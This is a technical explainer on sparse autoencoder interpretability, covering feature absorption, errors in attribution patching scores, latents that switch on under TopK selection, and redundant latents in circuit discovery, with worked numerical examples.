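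### Absorption and splitting

Feature splitting is a related effect, in which a wider or sparser SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. One of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has two latents for words starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. A researcher can find both, label them and put them in a circuit. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where more is lost, because the SAE has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

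With absorption, the general latent still appears to cover everything, but it has exceptions missing from its label. Chanin and colleagues distinguish absorption from splitting by training classifiers on the best one, two, three or more latents and comparing their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. They count a gain above 0.03 as a split. For L, adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. An absorbing latent adds little to such a classifier because it covers only the forms of one word.

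### The latent for "short"

The clearest case is in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on a typical token. Latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe trained on the model's activations detects the S. Latent 1085 is active instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

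The probe's weights give a direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active (presumably compared with latent 6510 on other S words), so it adds about as much of the S direction to the residual stream as latent 6510 does.

Chanin and colleagues then ablated each latent on "short", using the same metric as the "starts with E" experiment but with S as the right letter. Latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, and every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. This alone could mean that the model needs to recognise the word before it can spell it. They therefore removed the S direction $p$ (scaled to length 1) from the latent's decoder direction,

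$$v' = v - (v \cdot p)\,p,$$

and repeated the ablation. The effect disappeared. The removed component accounts for $0.12^2$, or 1.4 percent, of the direction's squared length, so nearly all of what latent 1085 writes is irrelevant to the spelling task. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though for one word only.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues look for words on which the probe finds the right letter but all the main latents for that letter, including any splits, are inactive. They estimate every latent's effect on these words with integrated gradients. They count a word as absorption if the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe gets right.

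The absorption rate rises with the SAE's width and sparsity. It probably understates the problem, because it excludes words where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent is still weakly active. The measurement also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, attention has moved the information about the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating latents at the word itself no longer has much effect.

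In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) revised the measure to include partial absorption and several absorbing latents. They also replaced the ablation with a latent's contribution to the probe direction, so their rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). Using SAEBench, Bussmann and colleagues found an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE had about 65,000 latents, with an average of 40 active per token.

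Allowing more latents to be active reduces absorption but makes the letter latents less precise. Chanin and colleagues found that the letter latents of very sparse SAEs miss many words that start with their letter, while those of less sparse SAEs are active on many words that start with other letters. No sparsity setting they tested performed as well as the probe.

### What absorption does to a circuit

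Suppose a spelling task uses 1,000 S words equally often. The general latent is active on 700 of them and has an effect of 6 on each. Each of the other 300 words has its own absorbing latent, also with an effect of 6. Averaged over all 1,000 words, the general latent has an effect of 4.2 and each absorbing latent has an effect of 0.006, so a threshold of 0.1 keeps only the general latent. If nothing else affects the metric, this one-latent circuit has a faithfulness of 0.7. Reaching 0.9 requires adding 200 absorbing latents, each of which raises faithfulness by 0.001.

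Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a model's behaviour may take many more latents than researchers expect. In one of their experiments, which fits this warning, they tried to change the letter that Gemma 2 2B gives for a word by zeroing the latent for the right letter and activating the latent for another. This often worked in the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, but the averages combine words on which the edit succeeded completely with words on which it had no effect. Absorption would explain the failures, because zeroing an inactive latent changes nothing, but the researchers didn't check this word by word.

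A circuit for the single prompt about "short" would include latent 1085, so we can still find the latent by its attribution score. But absorption makes the circuit hard to interpret, because someone who labels latents by the texts that activate them most would call this one "short" and might not realise that it supplies the letter.

The variation between words is also partly a product of the SAE. The probe finds the letter along the same direction for "short" as for other S words, so the model may handle them all alike even though their circuits contain different latents. In contrast, the differences between name orders that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small come from the signals the model's own attention heads use. If a probe is available, researchers can test whether variation comes from the SAE or the model by ablating the probe direction and checking whether the effect is similar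 for every word. This requires labels for the property, which SAEs are supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether absorption explains the "starts with E" failures

In the "starts with E" experiment, the leading latent on a failure prompt, such as the one with "Env", could be an absorbing latent for that word. If so, its decoder direction would contain some of the "starts with E" direction and should overlap with those of the two main latents. The overlap was above 0.025 in only 6 percent of failures.

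We can use the S latents to estimate roughly how much overlap absorption predicts. Chanin and colleagues report that absorbing latents usually have a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Latent 1085's similarity is 0.12, and that of the general latent, 6510, must be about 0.6, five times as large. If an absorbing latent and the general latent share nothing except the probe direction, their similarity to each other is the product of their similarities to the probe. That gives $0.12 \times 0.6 \approx 0.07$ for latent 1085 and 0.03 to 0.09 for the whole range.

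All these values are above the 0.025 threshold, but chance overlap between the remaining parts of the two directions scatters them by about 0.017. With that scatter, between 60 percent and nearly all absorbing latents should still exceed the threshold. Random directions would exceed it about 22 percent of the time, and sharing part of the E direction should only increase that figure. The observed 6 percent is therefore evidence against absorption as the main explanation.

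A latent with less overlap could still carry information about the letter if it were active enough. With an overlap below 0.025, its similarity to the probe would be below about 0.04. To make the same contribution as the general latent, it would have to be more than 14 times as active, compared with five times for "short".

The estimate applies a result for S at layer 3 to E at layer 5, in a different SAE. If the two main E latents had a similarity of 0.2 with an E probe instead of 0.6, the predicted overlap would fall to between 0.01 and 0.03, and many absorbing latents would miss the threshold. A few latents could also account for most of the failures, which would make 6 percent of prompts a poor guide to the share of latents. Repeating the projection test would avoid both problems. This would involve training an E probe at layer 5, removing its direction from the leading latent on each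 failure prompt, and checking whether the latent's effect disappears.

The experimenters suggest another possibility, which they call feature absorption by attribution and label speculative. In this case, the main latent can still be active, but a different latent takes over raising the logit of " E" on certain words. One objection they give is that ordinary absorption reduces the sparsity penalty, while changing which latent affects the logits has no comparable effect.

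The objection holds for a main latent that stays fully active, but partial absorption does reduce the penalty. In the toy model, the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 while the specific latent supplied most of property 0. A latent in that state still counts as active but would have a much lower attribution score. However, partial absorption also puts part of the general direction into the specific latent, so we would expect the same overlap that the experimenters mostly didn't find.

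### Autoencoders designed to reduce absorption

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE changes the training loss so that absorption has a cost. It orders the latents and requires the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the activation without the rest, for several values of $m$:

$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2.$$

The Gemma 2 2B experiment used the first 2,048 latents, then four larger sets, the largest containing all 65,536. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest set and "short" is only in a larger one. On the word "short", with activation $g + s$, the smallest set has a squared error of 1 if the general latent is active and 2 if it isn't. The general latent therefore has to stay active even though a specific one exists.

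With 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, instead of three. It explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 72, and training took about 50 percent longer. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse with width in all seven designs they compared, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. However, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which accompanies a set of trained SAEs, warns that feature hedging may distort the general latents in Matryoshka SAEs. Hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents and mixes correlated properties into one, and the smallest sets in a Matryoshka SAE are short of latents by design.

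*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each specific latent has an assigned parent and can be active only if the parent is. On GPT-2 small, absorption was about as low as with Matryoshka SAEs. A third design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, had more absorption than a TopK SAE. The tree rules out full absorption only between a latent and its ancestors, and each latent has only one immediate parent. For example, the word "short" starts with S and is an adjective. If the latents for "starts with S" and "adjective" are on separate branches, a "short" latent under "adjective" could still absorb "starts with S". Tree SAEs also have many latents that are never active.

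Neither paper's main experiments test circuits. The closest are spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from the SHIFT experiment with professors and nurses. Both tests ablate latents and measure the effect on a classifier of the activations, without running the rest of the language model. Matryoshka SAEs did well on both, but their advantage on SCR didn't appear in the smaller Pythia-160M.

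*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that both tests are also unreliable. With 500 latents ablated, scores on both tests fell as SAEs were trained longer, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With 50 latents ablated, the TPP score of the same SAE had a standard deviation across random seeds of 23 percent of its mean. Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure, so these findings don't cast doubt on the fall in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but the evidence that lower absorption helps with anything like a circuit is weak.

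Google has nevertheless adopted the approach. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, partly for circuit analysis. Google DeepMind (2025) says that Matryoshka training fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. A direct test for circuits would be to train a Matryoshka and a BatchTopK SAE of the same width, select latents for the first-letter task from each, and compare how many latents each needs to reach the same faithfulness. In the invented example with 1,000 words, a general latent active on 950 of them would reach a faithfulness of 0.95 alone, while the one active on 700 would also need 250 absorbing latents.

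## Errors in attribution scores

A latent can have a large effect on every prompt and still miss the threshold, because its attribution score is only an estimate and can be far too small. Overestimates do less harm, because researchers can ablate the selected latents one at a time and drop any that turn out not to matter. This check doesn't cover latents whose scores were too low for them to be selected.

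### Saturation

Take an invented latent that makes a later attention head attend to the subject of the sentence. An attention weight can't exceed 1, so once the latent is active enough, extra activity changes almost nothing. If the latent's activation is $a$, let the head's weight on the subject be $1/(1+e^{4-2a})$, and let the head add 4 times that weight to the metric:

$$m(a) = \frac{4}{1+e^{4-2a}}.$$

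| Activation | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4.00 | 3.99 | 3.84 | 2.76 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Gradient | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 1.71 | 1.12 | 0.14 |

On the prompt under study, the latent's activation is 6. Setting it to zero lowers the metric from 4.00 to 0.07, an effect of −3.93. The first-order score is the gradient at 6 (0.0027) times the change in activation (−6), which is −0.016. A threshold of 0.1 therefore excludes the latent, although the head can't find the subject without it.

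Integrated gradients recovers the effect because it measures the gradient at several points on the steep part of the curve. With ten points, from 0 to 5.4 in steps of 0.6, the gradient averages 0.66 and the score is −3.96.

The error also depends on which of the latent's two activations is the starting point. If the latent is at 0 on the clean prompt and 6 on the patch prompt, the first-order score is $0.14 \times 6 = 0.85$. This is still less than a quarter of the true effect, but enough to pass the threshold.

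Ten points can also be too few. If the head's weight jumped from 0 to 1 somewhere between activations of 1.8 and 2.4 and stayed flat everywhere else, the gradient would be close to zero at all ten points, and integrated gradients would miss the latent too.

### Saturated attention

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared first-order scores with exact effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their nodes were neurons and the parts of attention heads, not latents. Many of the worst underestimates were for queries and keys. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token it can attend to. A softmax then turns the dot products of the query with the keys into attention weights that sum to 1. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, as in the example above.

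Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for what comes after it:

$$\hat{I} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{patched}} - w_k^{\text{clean}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial w_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the head's attention weight on token $k$. Suppose a head puts 0.999 of its attention on one name, and patching that name's key would reduce this to 0.269. If the metric changes by 4 per unit of weight, the corrected score is $(0.269 - 0.999) \times 4 = -2.92$, whereas the uncorrected score is about −0.03. Correcting the scores for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward runs.

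A latent in the residual stream can change many queries and keys. Applying the same correction to latents therefore means recomputing attention weights separately for each latent, which takes more compute.

### Effects that cancel

A latent can raise the metric directly, through the residual stream, while also lowering it through a later layer. Suppose the direct effect is $+3.0$ and the indirect effect is $-2.5$, so the total is $+0.5$. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 20 percent, the attribution score is $3.0 - 3.0 = 0$. A threshold of 0.1 would then exclude the latent, even though its true effect is five times that threshold.

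The remedy in AtP\* is called GradDrop. It computes the scores once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer, and combines the absolute values:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_\ell\right|.$$

Suppose that, in a six-layer model, the latent belongs to the MLP output of layer 2 and the opposing effect passes through layer 4. Blocking layer 4 leaves only the direct effect and gives a score of 3.0, while blocking any of the other five layers gives 0. GradDrop gives $3.0/5 = 0.6$. It divides by $L - 1$ because blocking the latent's own layer always gives 0. In a 36-layer model, the same latent would score $3.0/35 \approx 0.09$, so it can still fall below a fixed threshold, although it would rank far above latents with a score of zero.

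Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on a prompt where Pythia-12B had to name the country Barcelona is in. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that plain first-order scores had underestimated most. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as one would expect if cancellation had hidden them. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect paths.

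Near-perfect cancellation depends on the exact numbers and often doesn't recur on the next prompt, so averaging over many prompt pairs can reduce the error it causes. GradDrop therefore helped less when the researchers averaged this way, and they recommend plain first-order scores for neurons in that case.

### Checking the nodes that scored low

Either correction can still miss nodes that matter, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check on the nodes outside the top of the ranking. They patch random subsets of those nodes, including each node with the same probability $p$, and record how much the metric changes. For each node, they compare the average change when the subset contains the node with the average when it doesn't. Each run gives information about every node, so the check needs far fewer runs than patching the nodes one by one.

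For example, suppose the subsets with a certain node change the metric by 1.30 on average and the subsets without it by 1.25, so the node's estimated effect is 0.05. If the standard error of that difference is 0.02, an effect of 0.10 or more would be at least 2.5 standard errors away, which rules it out with 99 percent confidence. The check finds the smallest effect it can rule out for every node outside the top of the ranking. If that is 0.10, none of those nodes has an effect above 0.10, at the chosen confidence level.

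The check was informative whether or not a large miss existed. In one test on nodes outside the top 1,024, the bound settled on the size of the largest miss fairly early. In another test, which had no large miss, the bound kept falling as the number of samples grew. The check assumes that effects roughly add up. If other nodes change a node's effect, the estimate is off by $p$ times the sum of those interactions, which is a reason to keep the subsets small.

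Latents can sometimes be tested exactly because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, most are inactive on a given run and so have no effect on it. The averages that Marks and colleagues report for their 19 SAEs imply that about 1,900 of roughly 620,000 latents are active on a typical token. Zeroing each active latent separately on a six-token prompt would take around 11,000 runs, compared with 3.7 million for all the latents. That is feasible for a few prompts on a model as small as Pythia-70M, but not for thousands of prompts on a large one.

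### How accurate the scores are for latents

Marks and colleagues compared scores with exact effects for the latents and SAE errors of Pythia-70M, using 30 sentences with a relative clause. The first-order scores were generally accurate, but they were often too low for the MLP in layer 0 (the first layer) and for the residual stream in the early layers. Integrated gradients was much more accurate for these nodes, so the researchers used it for their circuits.

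A circuit built with first-order scores would therefore be most likely to lack latents from the earliest layers. The faithfulness test for the agreement circuits starts at layer 2, so it would not have revealed this.

Score errors may also have contributed to the failures in the "starts with E" experiment, which used first-order scores at layer 5 of 26. If both main latents were so active on a prompt that later layers had saturated, both would get low scores. A latent with a smaller true effect could then rank first, and the prompt would count as a failure. To find out how many of the rankings were right, one could zero the two main latents and the top-ranked latent, one at a time, on each of the roughly 1,000 failure prompts, which would take about 3,000 runs.

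### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse what the first-order score leaves out by treating the metric as a straight line. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the error of the score is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. The remainder $\Phi$ grows at most with the cube of $\delta$, so it is small when $\delta$ is small. For a single latent, the first term is half the second derivative times the squared change in activation.

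In the earlier example, the activation of the latent for plural subjects went from 0 to 3 and its gradient rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.725, so the second derivative is 0.175. The missing term is therefore $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.175 \times 3^2 = 0.79$. Adding it to the first-order score of 0.6 gives the exact effect, 1.39.

The same term provides a warning sign. The reliability score divides its size by the size of the first-order estimate $\hat{\Delta}$:

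$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

For the plural latent this is $0.79/0.6 \approx 1.3$, which means that the omitted term is larger than the estimate itself. (A higher reliability score thus means a less reliable estimate.)

The correction requires only the Hessian's product with $\delta$, which takes one extra backward pass to compute. Computing the whole Hessian would take far too much computation. On Zhang and Wang's hardware, the corrected scores took just under three times as long to compute as the plain ones. When $\delta$ is large, they split it into several steps and apply the correction at each step.

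Splitting matters for the saturated latent described at the start of this section. Where the metric is flat, its second derivative is also close to zero, so a single correction hardly helps.

| Method | Estimated effect of zeroing the latent |
|---|---|
| First-order score | −0.016 |
| One second-order step | −0.11 |
| Five second-order steps | −4.11 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | −3.96 |
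| Exact | −3.93 |

The reliability score does reveal the problem, since it is 6 here. A sensible procedure would flag such latents and then ablate them exactly.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang's results imply that most of the error in a neuron's score arises in later layers, as they respond to the change in the neuron, rather than in the neuron's own activation function. They compared the curvature of that function with the curvature of the metric across the whole network. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). The easy correction, which uses only the neuron's own curvature, gave errors above 750 percent.

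They conclude that earlier remedies, including AtP\*, are incomplete because they rely on local curvature. This is too strong for GradDrop, the part of AtP\* that blocks paths through whole layers, because it uses no local curvature. They also tested their own reimplementation of AtP\*. They describe its GradDrop as suppressing components whose activation region changes, but Kramár and colleagues define a different procedure. In their comparison on attention heads in Pythia-410M, the error was 4.4 percent for first-order scores, 2.9 percent for AtP\* and 1.0 percent for the second-order correction, but the AtP\* figure may not represent the original method.

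In GPT-2 small, the second derivatives change fastest in layer 0 and more slowly in each later layer. This fits the finding that first-order scores are least accurate for early latents, whose effects pass through the most layers. But Gemma 2 2B shows no such trend, so early latents may not be the most prone to scoring errors in every model.

### What the correction achieves

The main experiments concern attention heads. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The two tasks are completing sentences with the correct one of two names and recalling facts.

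| Model and task | First-order | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to unusually large changes in activation, for which the remainder $\Phi$ is not small. Splitting the change into five steps brought the error below that of the first-order scores.

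The large errors that remain are puzzling because this version of integrated gradients moves one head at a time, so it should give the exact effect with enough points. On Pythia-410M, however, the error was 17.3 percent with ten points and 18.5 percent with 35. This suggests that something other than curvature contributes to the measured errors in that row, and possibly to those for facts in Gemma 2 2B.

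Moving one head at a time in integrated gradients also takes a lot of compute. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which adds up to about 25 GPU-days for one task. Moving all nodes together takes much less compute but measures something different. For example, if the metric is $A \times B$ and both latents are at 1, zeroing either one alone lowers the metric by 1. When both move toward zero together, the gradient for $A$ equals $B$'s current value, which averages 0.5 along the path, so each latent scores −0.5.

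One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small shows how these errors affect selection. On the task with two names, its exact effect is 0.765, which ranks 7th of 144. Its first-order score was 0.174, which ranked 27th, so a circuit of the 20 highest-scoring heads would have left it out. The corrected score of 0.404 recovered only part of the effect, but it moved the head up to 12th, high enough to be included. The head's reliability score of 1.32 had also flagged it.

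The flag catches most bad scores, but it also marks many good ones. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the scores that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged scores were off by that much.

The scores for latents have much less error to correct. The main text of the paper leaves the SAE encoder's nonlinearity to future work, but an appendix reports scores for latents in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with SAEs at layers 5 and 9 and about 2,500 latents per layer. The first-order scores already had a correlation of 0.9999 with the exact effects at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9, and the correction cut the small errors by more than 80 percent. A few scores could still be wrong despite such high correlations, but together with the results for Pythia-70M, these results suggest that errors in node scores are a minor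 reason for missing latents outside the early layers.

### Latents that switch on

The appendix measures how latents affect the model's output, but a circuit also has edges between latents, and the encoder's nonlinearity does matter for those. An inactive latent scores zero when the stand-in is zero, but if it is only just inactive, ablating an earlier latent could switch it on. The edge score doesn't capture this because it uses the gradient of the later latent's activation, which is zero while that latent is off.

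The TopK example from the background section illustrates the problem. The SAE keeps the two largest of four pre-activations, and an ablation in an earlier layer changes two of them slightly.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation before | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Activation before | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-activation after | 2.0 | 0.95 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
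| Activation after, according to the edges | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual activation after | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Latent 3's pre-activation rose by only 0.1, but its activation jumped from 0 to 1.0. The edges would show a weak link from the ablated latent to latent 2 and none to latent 3.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 16 or 32 are active on a token. Zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Even reducing a latent's activation by a tenth changed the selection in 19 to 25 percent of cases.

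Selection changes so easily because there is nearly always a latent just below the cut-off. When it changes, the latents that enter or leave account for 73 to 84 percent of the squared difference in activations. With ReLU SAEs, some latent also switched on or off in 69 percent of cases, but those latents accounted for only 5 percent of the squared difference. A ReLU latent starts from zero when it switches on, whereas a TopK latent jumps to about the cut-off. JumpReLU latents also jump, to at least their own threshold, so they may have the same problem, but the study didn't measure any JumpReLU pairs.

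### Selecting again

Li proposes a simple correction, the margin graph. It uses gradients to predict the change in every pre-activation, including those of inactive latents, and then applies the TopK rule again:

$$\hat{z} = \text{TopK}\left(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\right).$$

$p$ holds the pre-activations before the ablation, and $\hat{z}$ holds the predicted activations after it. This gives the right answer in the four-latent example. In a real model, the only remaining errors come from the curvature of the layer in between.

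The table gives the median size of the prediction error relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change would score 1. The first three rows are for the main pair of TopK SAEs, at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M.

| SAEs | Change to one latent | Error with the old selection | Error after selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK | halved | 0.702 | 0.042 |
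| TopK | reduced by a tenth | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| ReLU | set to zero | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The cut-off has to change with the pre-activations. Li also tried comparing the predicted pre-activations with the cut-off from before the ablation. Over all three sizes of change, this gave an error of 0.516 on the same TopK pair, compared with 0.033 for selecting the latents again.

The correction works less well when one ablates many latents together. When Li zeroed all 16 active latents at a token, the error was 0.670 after selecting again and 0.631 with the old selection. Gradients are a poor guide for a change this large. Using integrated gradients before selecting again kept the error at or below 0.124.

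Latents just below the cut-off also affect comparisons between graphs from different SAEs. Li trained six pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, and tried to reconstruct one pair's graph from another's. The reconstruction captured 85 percent of the graph using all of the other pair's latents, but only 47 percent using just the active ones. Restoring the 10 percent of inactive latents nearest the cut-off recovered about three quarters of the loss. A latent may therefore be missing from one graph while its counterpart appears in another only because the two fell on opposite sides of the cut-off.

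### Better latents, worse predictions of the output

When Li tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, more accurate predicted activations surprisingly gave worse predictions of what the model does. For each ablation at layer 3, Li inserted the predicted activations at layer 4, ran the rest of the model, and compared the resulting change in the difference between the two verbs' logits with the change that the real ablation caused.

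| Prediction | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Old selection | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Selecting again | 0.285 |

The reason is that the test held the SAE error at its value from before the ablation. In the four-latent example, suppose the decoder directions of latents 2 and 3 are perpendicular, and the model's activation contains 1.0 of latent 2's direction and 0.9 of latent 3's. Before the ablation, latent 2 is on and supplies the 1.0, while the SAE error contains the 0.9. Afterwards, latent 3 is on, and the SAE error contains the 0.95 that latent 2 no longer supplies.

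| | Along latent 2's direction | Along latent 3's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation before | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Real activation after | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Right latents, old SAE error | 0 | 1.9 |
| Old selection, old SAE error | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The real activation barely changes, and the old selection comes close to it despite having the wrong latents. Combining the right latents with the old SAE error counts latent 3's direction almost twice and omits latent 2's completely. On the public TopK pairs, latents entering and leaving the selection typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's own change, and a change in the SAE error cancelled the excess.

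A missing edge to a latent that switches on is therefore partly a fault in the description, because the SAE error already contained much of what the latent represents. On the agreement task, the latents that switched on accounted for only 8 percent of the ablation's effect on the output. This result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, so such latents may matter more elsewhere. The node scores that Marks and colleagues use don't have this problem, because the latents and SAE error add up to the model's real activation whichever latents are on.

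Researchers can still use an inactive latent's gradient to estimate what the latent could do, because the gradient depends only on the latent's decoder direction and the gradient at the activation. Kramár and colleagues suggest using gradients this way to look for latents that would have a large effect if something activated them. For example, a latent with a gradient of 0.2 and a typical activation of 5 would have an estimated effect of 1.0, even though its attribution score is zero. Because this estimate only describes what the latent could do, it isn't a reason to include the latent in a circuit for this prompt.

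Rerunning the layer is usually the better way to find out which latents an ablation switches on. Li found that this took 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions at one token on a data-centre GPU, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

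## Redundant and cooperating latents

Measuring every latent's effect exactly would avoid the errors in attribution scores but could still miss latents that matter. If two latents can each produce an effect alone, removing only one changes nothing, so testing latents one at a time shows no effect for either.

In the simplest example, a later unit adds up two latent activations, $a$ and $b$, but can't exceed 1:

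$$y = \min(1, a + b).$$

On the prompt under study, both latents have an activation of 1.

| Latents removed | $a + b$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 |
| the first | 1 | 1 |
| the second | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either of the two latents alone leaves $y$ at 1, so each has an exact indirect effect of 0, but ablating both lowers $y$ to 0. Ablating latents one at a time therefore doesn't detect their joint effect, although it does detect what the gradient misses when a single latent's effect saturates.

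### When integrated gradients give credit

The gradient is zero at $a = b = 1$, so both first-order scores are zero. With integrated gradients, the result depends on which activations move. If $a$ falls from 1 to 0 while $b$ stays at 1, their sum never drops below 1, so $y$ stays flat and $a$ scores 0. If both fall together, $y$ is flat for the first half of the path and then falls. Each latent's gradient averages 0.5, so each scores −0.5, and the two scores sum to the joint effect of −1.

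The scores always add up in this way when all the units move together along a straight line. *SCALAR* (2025), which scores connections between the latents of different SAEs, relies on this property.

Marks and colleagues appear to move all the latents of one SAE together, because otherwise the computation their method needs would also grow with the number of latents. Two redundant latents in the same SAE would therefore each score −0.5, enough to pass a threshold of 0.1. If they were in different layers, each would move while the other stayed at its normal value, and both would score 0.

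Sharing credit among redundant latents can also push them below the threshold. With $n$ redundant latents in one SAE, each gets $1/n$ of the effect. If the total effect is 1, twenty latents would score 0.05 each, and a threshold of 0.1 would exclude them all.

The scores also don't distinguish redundant latents from cooperating ones. In the earlier example with the metric $A \times B$, the model needs both latents, and each also scored −0.5.

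### Overdetermination

Mueller argues that the problem comes from the idea of causation behind most interpretability methods. In the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. The theory has trouble with overdetermination, where each of several causes is enough to produce the event. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so under this theory neither rock caused it to break.

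Something similar could happen in a network when two units feed a third that is close to its maximum activation. Mueller gives the example of a unit that predicts country names and has two inputs, one that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms. On a narrow set of prompts, both inputs may always be active, so ablating either one alone would have little effect. More varied prompts would include some that activate only one of them.

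A related case is preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Mueller says that ablation would find the first cause but not the back-up. That is true only if the back-up is imperfect, because if Billy's rock would have broken the bottle just as well, removing Suzy's doesn't change whether it breaks.

Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the missed causes would follow a systematic pattern. That would be a problem even if missing a few causes were otherwise acceptable with so many units to search. Because effects in neural networks are a matter of degree, a redundant unit might still show a small effect, but a threshold would exclude it if the effect fell below the cutoff.

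The argument describes a possible failure without establishing how often it occurs. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several units cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, and ablation can detect each one.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe redundancy and cooperation as logic gates in which several units feed a receiver. In an AND gate the receiver needs all of the units, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each makes its own contribution. Their toy OR gate computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $x$ is the sum of the inputs. With two inputs $a$ and $b$, this equals $\min(1, a + b)$.

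The direction of the intervention determines which gates a search can find. Noising starts from the clean prompt and replaces one activation with its value on a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one clean activation. The table shows how much the receiver's output changes in the toy model. All inputs are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt, except the ADDER's second input, which is 1.5 when clean.

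| Gate | Noising first input | Noising second input | Denoising first input | Denoising second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| ADDER | −1 | −1.5 | +1 | +1.5 |

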